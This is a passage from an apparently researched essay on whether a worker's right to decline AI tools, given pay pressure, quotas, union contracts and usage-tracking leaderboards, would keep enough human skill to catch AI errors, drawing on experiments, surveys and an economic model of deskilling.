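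The evidence of harm is weaker over whole courses. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 people learning to program. Students who could use AI in the exam scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students who had learned without it. When nobody could use AI in the exam, the difference between students who had learned with AI and those who had not was −0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). That interval is consistent with moderate harm or a small benefit, but not with an average loss as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

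However, courses have safeguards that many jobs lack. Teachers choose exercises in a sensible order, and students know that an exam is coming. Only three of the ten studies lasted more than ten weeks, and many didn't control how much students used the AI. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that let students use AI but interviewed them about their code. Their exam scores didn't differ significantly from those of students in the two earlier semesters. The interviews may have kept students from handing in code they didn't understand, though the course also changed its teaching format.

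The most encouraging result comes from an experiment outside programming that closely resembles an opt-in rule. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed one group to use AI, which about 70% of its members did, and forbade it to the other. When tested without AI, the group allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

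Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. That group wrote better essays with AI, but their advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote without it. Here too, students chose how to use AI.

Differences in incentives may explain why these students gained while Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The programmers knew a quiz was coming, but their pay didn't depend on their scores, and they were told to work quickly. The tasks also differed, since knowing facts about gene editing is different from being able to debug a program. If incentives do explain the gap, newcomers can build skill while using AI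 when they are trying to learn, but tend not to when they are trying to finish a task. Making AI use optional doesn't change the fact that most employers pay people to finish tasks.

Longer-term results are scarcer and less encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The study wasn't randomised and concerned schoolchildren, but it covers a far longer period than any of the programming trials.

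The benefits of AI may also go to people who are already skilled. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. If this is common, an opt-in rule could work well for veterans and still fail newcomers.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

No experiment has tracked professional programmers' skills over several years, so the evidence about their daily work comes mostly from their own reports. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude for 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they still spent much of their time guiding the AI and checking its output.

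Some engineers said they were missing out on what they used to learn by solving problems by hand. One explained that someone debugging a hard problem reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude often takes the engineer straight to the problem instead. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI, and can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

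Anthropic's engineers also had more AI work to supervise. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. In February 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, took without human input averaged about 10 per session. By August, it averaged about 21. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it.

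The engineers disagreed about how much this matters. One admitted to losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". This fits the evidence that people relearn quickly, but relearning is little help to a reviewer who has to catch an error at first sight. Some engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to maintain their skills, even when they knew Claude could handle it.

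A senior engineer said they used AI mainly when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by doing the work "the hard way". They thought that early in a career it would take deliberate effort to keep improving instead of blindly accepting the AI's output. Another was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but believed these colleagues got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The two accounts differ on how AI affects junior engineers' learning, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skill to see which was right.

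The survey wasn't anonymous, and everyone in it worked for a company that sells the tool, so people may have played down their worries. Those with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer. The findings describe unusually keen early users, who used models that Anthropic has since improved on.

### New skills in place of old ones

Many programmers reply that their trade has always let old skills go. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, but modern languages now do this automatically. As a result, most programmers no longer have a deep understanding of memory, and few miss it. On this view, AI is the next step, and newcomers should learn to specify what a program must do, review the result and design large systems. An Anthropic employee advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to study higher-level concepts.

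For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. Overall, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors "supervisory engineering work". *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes developers who hand over routine tasks but make the decisions themselves, and others who improve their reasoning by comparing their approach with the AI's alternatives.

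AI also lets people take on work they would once have avoided. Anthropic's engineers said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it, and many had moved into areas outside their specialty. *ChatGPT* (2026) reports a small study in which developers had to change an unfamiliar program. Two developers with only a moderate understanding of the code succeeded with AI, while all three with a moderate understanding who worked without AI failed.

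This is good evidence that people can do more with AI, but weaker evidence that they know more. One Anthropic engineer built a complex user interface that impressed the company's designers, then told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Vella and Blincoe measured how engineers thought their use of time had changed, which doesn't show whether the engineers had become better at review or design. They also asked about skill development in their questionnaires, but the article does not report the answers.

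The comparison with older programming languages is also weaker than it looks. Programmers could stop thinking about memory because the software that handles it is reliable enough that they rarely check it. They still have to check code written by AI, at least for important systems, and the older knowledge may help them do that.

The new skills may also depend on knowing how to write code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who translated the task into technical instructions for the agent understood their code better (74%) than those who pasted in the requirements (65%). Writing a precise specification may therefore be a form of practice, but it requires some knowledge of programming. Nobody has yet shown that newcomers can become good at specification, review or design without first writing a fair amount of code.

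### Fewer first jobs

Newcomers can also fail to build a skill because nobody hires them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data analysed by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. By September 2025, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its peak in late 2022. The fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

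The review warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers today will have no senior ones in five to ten years. This overstates the risk to any single company, which can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but it would be true of the industry if every company stopped hiring juniors. An opt-in rule protects employees from having to use AI, but it doesn't help beginners when employers give entry-level work to AI agents instead of hiring them.

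## Whether workers who may decline AI can afford to

A contract that forbids employers to require AI gives workers a formal freedom to decline it. They have practical freedom only if they can decline without losing pay, promotion or work. The third premise of the case for an opt-in rule is that workers allowed to decline AI have this practical freedom. If that is false, a whole workforce could have the right to work without AI and almost nobody would exercise it.

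In *The Right Against AI*, the blogger codingutopia describes a friend in marketing whose employer expects more blog posts than anyone could write without AI. The friend takes pride in her work and would like to use AI less, but she also wants to keep her job. The essay doesn't mention an order to use AI, but the quota makes one almost unnecessary. Other friends told the blogger that their employers now count AI use towards promotion.

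Employers can also pressure workers to use AI by setting deadlines that only AI users can meet, or by preferring to hire people who use it. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that companies are hiring "vibe coders", who build software mainly by telling an AI what they want, at an unprecedented rate. A right to decline AI that protects employees may not help an applicant who loses a job to a vibe coder.

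Sometimes AI is built into software that workers have to use. A committee of the American Association of University Professors surveyed about 500 of the association's members in December 2024 for its report *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*. Only 15% said they had to use AI, but nearly 81% had to use educational software such as the Canvas course system. The committee points out that such software includes predictive analytics even when its AI features are off. Lecturers can't decline analytics they don't know about, though these probably threaten their skill less than a program that drafts their lectures.

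Members who used AI for academic tasks mostly did so because they already had too much work or because their institutions undervalued the tasks. Only about one in ten of the people the committee invited took part, so the participants may not be typical academics. Still, an overworked lecturer who turns to AI might have chosen differently with a lighter workload.

### Employers that track AI use

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald (2026). A developer could meet that target with one small task a week. But an internal leaderboard called KiroRank also scored staff on how many *tokens* they used in Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and pay for AI use.

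Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told employees their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee said they had cheated to climb the leaderboard after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. These anonymous accounts don't show that anyone lost a promotion over a low score, but they do show that staff can feel compelled to use AI even when the company officially says the score doesn't matter.

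Amazon shut down the KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026. It said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools, though several employees suspected that the real reasons for the shutdown were cheating and cost. Amazon also said that the leaderboard "was not a formal or approved tool", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees* (2026). An opt-in rule that covered only official requirements would probably not have applied to it.

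At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker. Meta has since closed the leaderboard.

Amazon employees raised their AI usage scores by running AI agents far more than their work required, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". This suggests that a usage target may harm skill less than an output target. A developer can meet a usage target by giving an agent pointless work and still write the real code by hand, but can't fake twice as many finished features to meet an output target.

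Amazon's replacement for KiroRank closes that loophole by measuring how much AI-assisted code developers release. A developer who releases excellent code written entirely by hand would apparently score nothing.

Other employers grade AI use openly. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that companies are adding AI to their year-end performance reviews. One, the cybersecurity company Mimecast, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved. Its staff therefore have less reason to give AI as much work as possible, though someone who never used it would presumably still get a poor grade.

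### Two workers ranked by output

Colleagues can put pressure on one another without meaning to. Suppose an employer ranks two workers, Ana and Ben, by output and rewards whoever comes first. The illustrative numbers below represent how well off each worker ends up, counting pay, standing and skill.

| | Ben declines AI | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana declines AI** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
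| **Ana uses AI** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben declines AI, Ana's payoff is 4 if she uses it and 3 if she declines. If Ben uses it, her payoff is 2 if she uses it and 1 if she declines. She does better with AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Both therefore use it and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had declined. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A right to decline does not by itself change these payoffs, so both workers would still use AI.

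One way to arrive at the numbers is to start both workers at 3. If only one uses AI, that worker wins the ranking and gains 2 points, and the other loses 2. Anyone who uses AI also loses 1 point's worth of skill. Call the stake in the ranking *R* and the value of the lost skill *s*. Whatever Ben does, Ana gains

*R* − *s* = 2 − 1 = 1

by switching to AI. She will decline only if *s* is greater than *R*.

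For some people it will be. A screenwriter who loathes AI loses more than skill by using it, and may accept a lower ranking to avoid it. But many workers will probably underestimate *s*, because the reward for a high ranking arrives at the next review, while skill fades over months or years. The confidence of Gillen's pilots also suggests that people may not notice how much skill they have lost.

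The size of *R* depends partly on what the employer measures. When AI adds little or nothing to a worker's output, AI users gain little advantage from a ranking by output but still come out on top in a ranking by AI use. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, and its chief operating officer said the spending had not produced a measurable increase in projects or productivity, according to The Next Web. An employer in that position could stop ranking workers by AI use and lose very little.

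The example also leaves out agreements between workers. Two people who share an office might agree to work without AI, and each would notice if the other cheated. A hundred people would find it much harder to make and enforce such an agreement. An opt-in rule doesn't help them enforce it, because it leaves each of them free to use AI.

### What unions have won and what they have asked for

Some union contracts let employers require AI. The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents film and stage crews, and its main Hollywood agreement covers some 50,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). Under IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024*, a producer "may require employees to use any AI System". An employee can ask to be consulted first, but only if the production schedule leaves time. An arbitrator who hears a dispute may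 not restrict the use of AI.

The Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE, has similar terms. Its 2024 agreement with the major studios doesn't let animators opt out of generative AI, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. Three members of the Guild's negotiating committee opposed the deal because of its AI terms, but the membership ratified it (*Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

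The 2024 deal provides for notification and consultation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under The Animation Guild's contract with Sony Pictures Animation, *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026), Sony must give written notice to anyone it might require to use generative AI. Employees who ask for a consultation may suggest alternatives, but Sony can still insist that they use it. A writer on an animated film there may therefore have to use a program that a Writers Guild member on a live-action film could refuse.

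The same contract gives employees a much stronger right to refuse to have their face or voice scanned for use in a film. Sony needs an employee's consent and may not make it a condition of employment. In the contract's example, about copying a voice, Sony must also take "no adverse action" against an employee who refuses. The negotiators evidently knew how to protect employees from punishment for refusing, but they did so for the use of employees' likenesses and not for the way employees do their work.

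IATSE's main agreement and the Sony contract both treat training as the preferred response to new technology. The training is meant to prepare people to operate AI systems or move into other jobs. Neither contract sets aside time for workers to maintain the skills that AI replaces.

Unions and professional bodies ask for more than these contracts provide. The AAUP committee comes closest to giving workers practical freedom to decline. It recommends that academic staff be able to opt out of technology without added burden or worse working conditions. It also wants an outside body to review any system that sets performance quotas before an employer uses it, and it wants staff to be able to challenge a technology if a review finds that it causes deskilling. Universities don't have to follow these recommendations.

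In its 2024 AI policy, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) supports a right to reject AI completely, but only in fields where its use would be inappropriate or too risky, such as medical decisions. The ACTU justifies this right by the public interest, which fits the argument about oversight better than the Writers Guild's concern with credit and pay does. The ACTU also envisages workers deciding that "they will not adopt AI for certain applications". If workers made that decision together and kept to it, they would escape Ana and Ben's dilemma, because no one could get ahead by using AI. But this would be a ban chosen by the workers, and it would remove the individual choice that defines an opt-in rule.

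The ACTU's passage on refusal doesn't cover what happens to a worker's targets or pay afterwards, though elsewhere in the policy the ACTU promises to bargain so that new technology doesn't intensify work. Its later proposal, *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*, would require employers to reach binding agreements with their workforce, including guarantees on job security and skills development, before introducing AI.

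The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents American telecommunications, media and technology workers, proposes a narrower right. Its *People-Powered Principles for AI* would let workers refuse work on AI systems that they consider unethical. A call-centre worker who had no moral objection to an AI assistant but wanted to stay in practice might not qualify. The union's other principles, which include guarding against speed-up, may help that worker more. In 2023 the union also promised to resist AI-based decisions to raise quotas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Communications Union Sets AI Plan as Tech Organizing Ramps Up* (2023).

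| Text | Status | May the employer require AI? | Do the AI terms bar penalties for declining it? | Do they deal with targets or workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild, Article 72 | Contract | Not programs that write scripts | AI use can't be a condition of employment | No |
| IATSE, 2024 | Contract | Yes | No | No |
| The Animation Guild and Sony, 2025 | Contract | Yes, with notice for generative AI | No, only for refusing a scan | No |
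| AAUP | Recommendations | Staff should be able to opt out | Yes, opting out should not worsen working conditions | Outside review of quota systems |
| ACTU, 2024 | Policy | Not where AI is inappropriate or too risky | Not specified | Bargaining against work intensification |
| CWA | Bargaining principles | Not if the worker considers the system unethical | Not specified | Resistance to speed-up and higher quotas |

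In this group, the only texts that deal with targets are proposals rather than contracts. The unions behind these proposals will also have to bargain with employers who want the opposite. Companies are seeking contract language that preserves management's right to use technology as it changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

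Most American workers have no union contract. Unions represented 11.2% of workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The share was about 36% in education, training and library jobs, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Programmers, whose AI use employers track most visibly, are therefore among the least likely to have a contract that could protect them.

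Journalists with contracts have sometimes enforced them. The NewsGuild, part of the CWA, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI terms. Politico's reporters took the company to arbitration after it introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and managers dismantled the tools.

Contracts like these may still do little to preserve skill. Under the union's agreement with the Associated Press, the news agency may use generative AI only with "the direct involvement and oversight of employees", according to Speed Matters' *CWA Chief of Staff delivers AI recommendations to Global Union in Geneva*. The quoted terms require human oversight but don't protect the skills employees need to catch the AI's mistakes.

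### Judging workers against an unassisted baseline

The essay by codingutopia proposes a stronger right, under which employers could not fire anyone for refusing AI and would have to base quotas and performance expectations on what a person could do in the same time without it. The marketing employee's quota would then be a number of blog posts she could write herself.

In the example of Ana and Ben, this would guarantee Ana 3 if she declined AI, whatever Ben did. Suppose the employer still rewarded extra output, so that whoever used AI alone got 4. Ana would now do better to decline if Ben used AI (3 instead of 2), but she would still do better to use it if he declined (4 instead of 3). One of them would probably use AI and the other wouldn't. In a large team whose members were randomly matched in such pairs, workers would do equally well by using AI or declining it when half of them used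 it.

Half the team would stay in practice, which would be a large improvement on a team in which everyone uses AI. To remove all temptation to use AI, the employer would also have to stop rewarding the extra output that people produce with it. But then AI users would have little reason to produce more, and the employer would lose much of the benefit of AI.

The employer's first objection is cost. If AI cuts the time for a task to a fraction *f* of what it takes unaided, a worker with usage share *u* needs

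(1 − *u*)(1/*f* − 1)

more time, as a proportion, than a colleague who uses AI for everything. The extra time depends heavily on how much the AI helps:

| Time that AI saves on each task | One task in 20 unaided | Half the tasks unaided | All tasks unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% more time | 9% more | 18% more |
| 80% | 20% more time | 200% more | 400% more |

The gain in the first row is close to that at the hospital that used AI to plan radiation treatment. An employer there could let staff do an occasional plan by hand at almost no cost. Where AI saves 80% of the time, a worker who declined it altogether would take five times as long as a colleague who used it, and few employers would willingly pay both the same. An unassisted baseline is therefore cheapest where AI helps least, but workers in those jobs also need it least because they can most easily keep up without AI. As AI gets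 faster, both the pressure to use it and the cost of protecting people from that pressure will grow.

A company that judged its staff by what people can produce without AI could lose business to a competitor that didn't, so companies face a version of Ana and Ben's choice. An industry-wide contract reduces this problem. The Hollywood studios bargain together, so no studio under the Writers Guild contract can gain an advantage over another by forcing its writers to use AI. Most industries have no such contract. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Bloomberg Government that without a law, unions have to win protections "contract by contract, court by court".

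A law could bind every company in a country, though not competitors abroad. The blogger doubts that such a law will pass and thinks it would take political will not seen in American labour law since 1938.

The objection about competition is weaker where mistakes have serious consequences. Staff who regularly practice without AI may be better at catching its errors, and if one missed error could kill a patient or crash an aircraft, that practice may be worth paying for. But managers will find it easy to cut, because the employer pays for it every month and benefits only when the AI fails.

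An unassisted baseline would also be difficult to measure. An employer could use records from before it adopted AI, but those records will become less relevant as the work changes, and some tasks people now do with AI have no earlier record. It could instead measure the workers who still decline AI, but they may be unusually fast or stubborn. If their skills have faded, the baseline will fall too, so the dosimetrists who became slower at planning by hand would have had an easier target.

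Employers would also need to know who was working unaided. A worwho claimed to decline AI but used it secretly would compare well against a baseline meant for people working without it. At Amazon, the cheating went the other way, and people inflated their AI use. To prevent secret use, employers would have to monitor how people worked, and pilots' fear of flight-data monitoring suggests that such records can discourage the practice they are supposed to protect. Even honest workers could misreport their AI use, because Google has built its Gemini AI into its office software and many code editors now offer AI suggestions by default.

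## What workers choose when the choice is theirs

Workers who could decline AI without losing pay or standing might still use it for nearly everything. If they did, the fourth premise of the case for an opt-in rule would be false. Nobody has measured how much work people do without AI under such a rule, but some programmers turned down a research group's offer to pay them to work without it.

### Programmers paid to work without AI

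METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up open-source developers. The developers chose their own projects and listed the tasks they wanted to do, so employers' targets probably had little influence on them. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task.

In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable. More developers than before were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

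METR's attempt to repeat its earlier study included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the study.

Pay may explain some of the reluctance. METR paid $150 an hour in its earlier study but $50 in this one. It believes that developers stayed away mainly because they now expected more from AI, and that the lower rate probably contributed. To separate the two causes, METR would have had to offer each developer one of the two rates at random. But hourly pay also gave developers a reason to accept unaided tasks, since anyone who worked more slowly without AI would have earned more per task.

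Under an opt-in rule, nobody would pay workers extra for the tasks they did unaided, so they might do even fewer of them. But the developers who stayed away had refused to give up AI for a random half of their tasks. Some of them might happily have written a tenth of their code by hand, which could be enough if programmers need little unaided work to stay in practice.

Developers mostly held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Given the choice, such a developer would practise on the tasks that AI does least well. This might preserve the skills people need when AI fails, but it would leave them out of practice at all the work they routinely hand over, which they still have to check.

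METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking them directly how much they valued AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR (2026) considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay anything, some respondents named more than their whole salary, and METR used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

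People who like AI this much may still be wrong about how much it helps them. METR's earlier study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks averaging about two hours each. Beforehand, they predicted that access to AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

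The condition that allowed AI was a small opt-in rule, because developers could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help. They could have avoided the slowdown, but they didn't know AI was slowing them down. The researchers had screen recordings and a randomised comparison group, but a developer who does a task only once can't tell how long it would have taken without AI.

These results come from early-2025 tools and are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers now. In METR's follow-up, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit because of the missing developers and tasks, and AI tools have improved considerably since then. The original study is still useful as evidence that experienced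 people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, in this case by about 40 percentage points.

People may be able to correct this mistake. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, and METR leans towards thinking that they remembered the earlier study and lowered their estimates. The staff may also do different work from the other groups, or may have lowered their estimates too far.

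People misjudge their performance and skill as well as their speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people scored higher on logical reasoning with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. The pilots described earlier were confident in manual skills that had declined. Workers who overestimate what AI adds and underestimate what they are losing will use it more than they would if they knew the facts.

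### Uneven use across the workforce

Programmers are unusually heavy users of AI. The polling company Gallup found that in August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey that included 20,275 American workers. Of these workers, 55% did not use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. So the people who have spent the longest acquiring expertise are the most likely to work with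 AI.

Some of the people in these surveys who work unaided have no AI tools at work or little use for them, so the surveys may overstate how many choose to work that way. Workplaces that make AI available offer a better comparison. *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp's analysis of Gallup's February 2026 survey, reports that 46% of employees without managerial roles in these workplaces used it at least a few times a week. More than half had access but used it less often or not at all.

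Some 46% of non-users in these workplaces preferred their current way of working, 43% worried about privacy, security or compliance, 43% had ethical objections and 39% didn't think AI could help with their work. Kemp doesn't discuss staying in practice as a reason for not using AI. People can still keep a skill without intending to, since someone who objects to AI on ethical grounds gets as much practice as someone who wants to maintain the skill. But a preference for familiar methods may not last as AI becomes familiar too, and people who see no use for AI may change their minds when it improves.

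AI use has grown quickly. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used Gallup data on more than 30,000 employees and found that the share of frequent users rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. The share of occasional users rose from 10% to 21%.

Workers also face some pressure in making these choices. In workplaces where AI is available, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who said almost everyone around them used AI also said their employer had expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people around them used it.

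Surveys of this kind measure how often people use AI, not what share of their tasks they use it for. Someone who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as a daily user, even though that share is near zero. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. If they are right, they are getting less practice at writing but may still be doing much of the thinking.

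Anthropic reports that programmers who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, roughly half of a standard working week. They chose to use a coding agent, so they are not typical even of programmers, but a usage share of about 0.5 is realistic for heavy users.

### A model of AI use and skill

Michael Caosun and Sinan Aral, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, have worked out what different usage shares might do to skill over several years. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that each worker has a maximum potential skill, *S̄*, and a current skill, *S*. Unaided work moves the worker towards their potential, and work done with AI lets skill fade. A single rate, κ, governs both:

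d*S*/d*t* = κ(1 − *u*)(*S̄* − *S*) − κ*uS*.

The first term is learning, which slows as the worker nears their potential. The second is forgetting, which is faster for people who have more skill to lose. Together they simplify to

d*S*/d*t* = κ*S̄*(1 − *u*) − κ*S*.

Skill stops changing when *S* = *S̄*(1 − *u*). A worker who uses AI for half their tasks therefore ends up with half their potential skill, however good they were at the start. The rate κ affects only how quickly they reach that level.

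Suppose a fully skilled worker (*S̄* = 1) adopts AI for half their tasks, and κ is 0.3 a year. Skill after *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = 0.5 + 0.5 · e^(−0.3*t*),

which gives 0.87 after one year, 0.70 after three and 0.61 after five. If the worker then gave up AI completely, half the lost skill would return in about 2.3 years.

To predict how much AI people will use, the model also needs an account of what they gain from it. Caosun and Aral write a worker's output as

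(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*.

The part before the plus sign is what the worker produces unaided. In the brackets, α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much more a skilled user gets out of it. A tool that fills in standard reports has a high α and a low β, because a partner gets little more from it than a new recruit does. Strategic advice has a low α and a high β. The γ term reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task gains them less.

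Whoever chooses *u* weighs output now against output later. Someone with a short horizon cares less about the skill that will be missing in ten years and so chooses more AI. In Caosun and Aral's example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets a usage share of 0.26. A worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill eventually settles at about 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under their own. (The formula gives 0.74 for a usage share of 0.26, but the paper prints 0.75.)

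An opt-in rule lets the worker make this choice, at least where pressure from targets and colleagues doesn't override it. Whether that is enough depends on how much skill oversight requires. If it required a skill of 0.80, the rule would determine whether the worker was skilled enough, but at 0.90 the worker would fall short under either choice. These thresholds are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to convert a skill level in this model into a chance of catching an error.

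### Why a well-informed worker might accept a loss

In the model, the worker who chooses 0.14 knows exactly how much skill they will lose. Caosun and Aral show that such a worker can still choose a path that leaves them producing less than if they had never used AI.

Adopting AI raises the worker's output at first but slightly lowers it in the long run. The paper doesn't give a value of γ for this example, but γ = 1 reproduces both usage shares. With that value, output rises by 15% on adoption, while the worker's skill is still intact, then declines slowly as skill fades. It stays above its original level for nearly eight years and ends up about 1% below it. For a worker who discounts the future at 10% a year, the whole path is worth about 2.5% more than working unaided throughout, so adopting AI is a reasonable choice.

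An Anthropic employee described a similar trade-off, telling the company that because AI makes output so quick, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

A shorter horizon makes people more willing to accept a long-run loss of output. In the simplest version of the model, where AI adds the same amount for everyone (β = 1), a person with a ten-year horizon accepts such a loss when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. With a three-year horizon, the range widens to about 0.48 to 1.52.

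Caosun and Aral use the term *augmentation trap* only for cases in which a worker would have been better off over their whole career without AI. In their model, workers who choose their own usage can't fall into this trap, because they could always have chosen not to use AI. This is a good argument that an opt-in rule protects workers, but it doesn't show that the rule protects oversight, because a worker can be better off with less skill.

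### How the same tool can drive workers apart

The argument for an opt-in rule has a second premise, about newcomers, which is weaker when AI replaces skill instead of rewarding it (β below 1). Less skilled workers then gain the most from AI, so they use it most, lose more skill and come to need it even more. Skilled workers gain little from it, so they keep practising and improve.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with workers whose potential skill is 5. If the workers consider only their current output, the paper's numbers imply that someone with skill *S* will use AI for a share of tasks equal to 1.25 − 0.35*S*, kept between 0 and 1. A novice with a skill of 1 uses AI for 90% of tasks. At that rate their skill would settle at 0.5, so it falls. As it falls they use more AI, until they use it for everything and their skill declines towards zero. A colleague who starts with a skill of 2 uses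 AI for 55% of tasks. At that rate their skill would settle at 2.25, so it rises, and they use less AI as they improve. Eventually they stop using it and reach their potential skill of 5.

The two workers have the same tool, the same freedom to use it and the same potential, but they are on opposite sides of a skill threshold of about 1.67, a third of what they could achieve. Below that threshold, an opt-in rule lets workers lose all their skill, which suggests that newcomers may need to build some skill before they get the choice.

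The example's dividing line of 1.67 applies only to workers who give no weight to their future skill. For workers who look ahead, the paper's formula has no real solution at these values, because it requires the square root of a negative number. These workers would use less AI at every level of skill, so fewer of them should slide toward zero skill. That endpoint is also hard to believe, given how much skill people retained in experiments after months without any practice.

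Existing surveys can't show whether this is happening. Lazer and colleagues found that 25% of workers aged 18 to 24 said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 44. That doesn't suggest that the youngest workers depend on AI most, but they also hold different jobs from older workers. A proper test would compare novices and experts doing the same work and follow them for several years.

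### The public's interest in competent overseers

Workers may value skill for reasons beyond their output, because it lets them change employers, pursue their own projects and understand things for themselves. Caosun and Aral include these benefits as an extra reward of ω per unit of skill, and show that workers with a higher ω use less AI. A software engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to stay in practice than one in a company town. A manager concerned only with output ignores these benefits, which gives the opt-in rule another advantage over letting managers decide.

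The same reasoning extends to the public, although this is an inference from the model, not one of its results. Patients and passengers benefit when the person overseeing an AI can catch its mistakes. Neither the manager's payoff nor the worker's includes this benefit, which economists call an *externality*, so neither party has a reason to preserve as much skill as the public would want. An opt-in rule moves the decision from the manager to the worker but still leaves out the public's interest.

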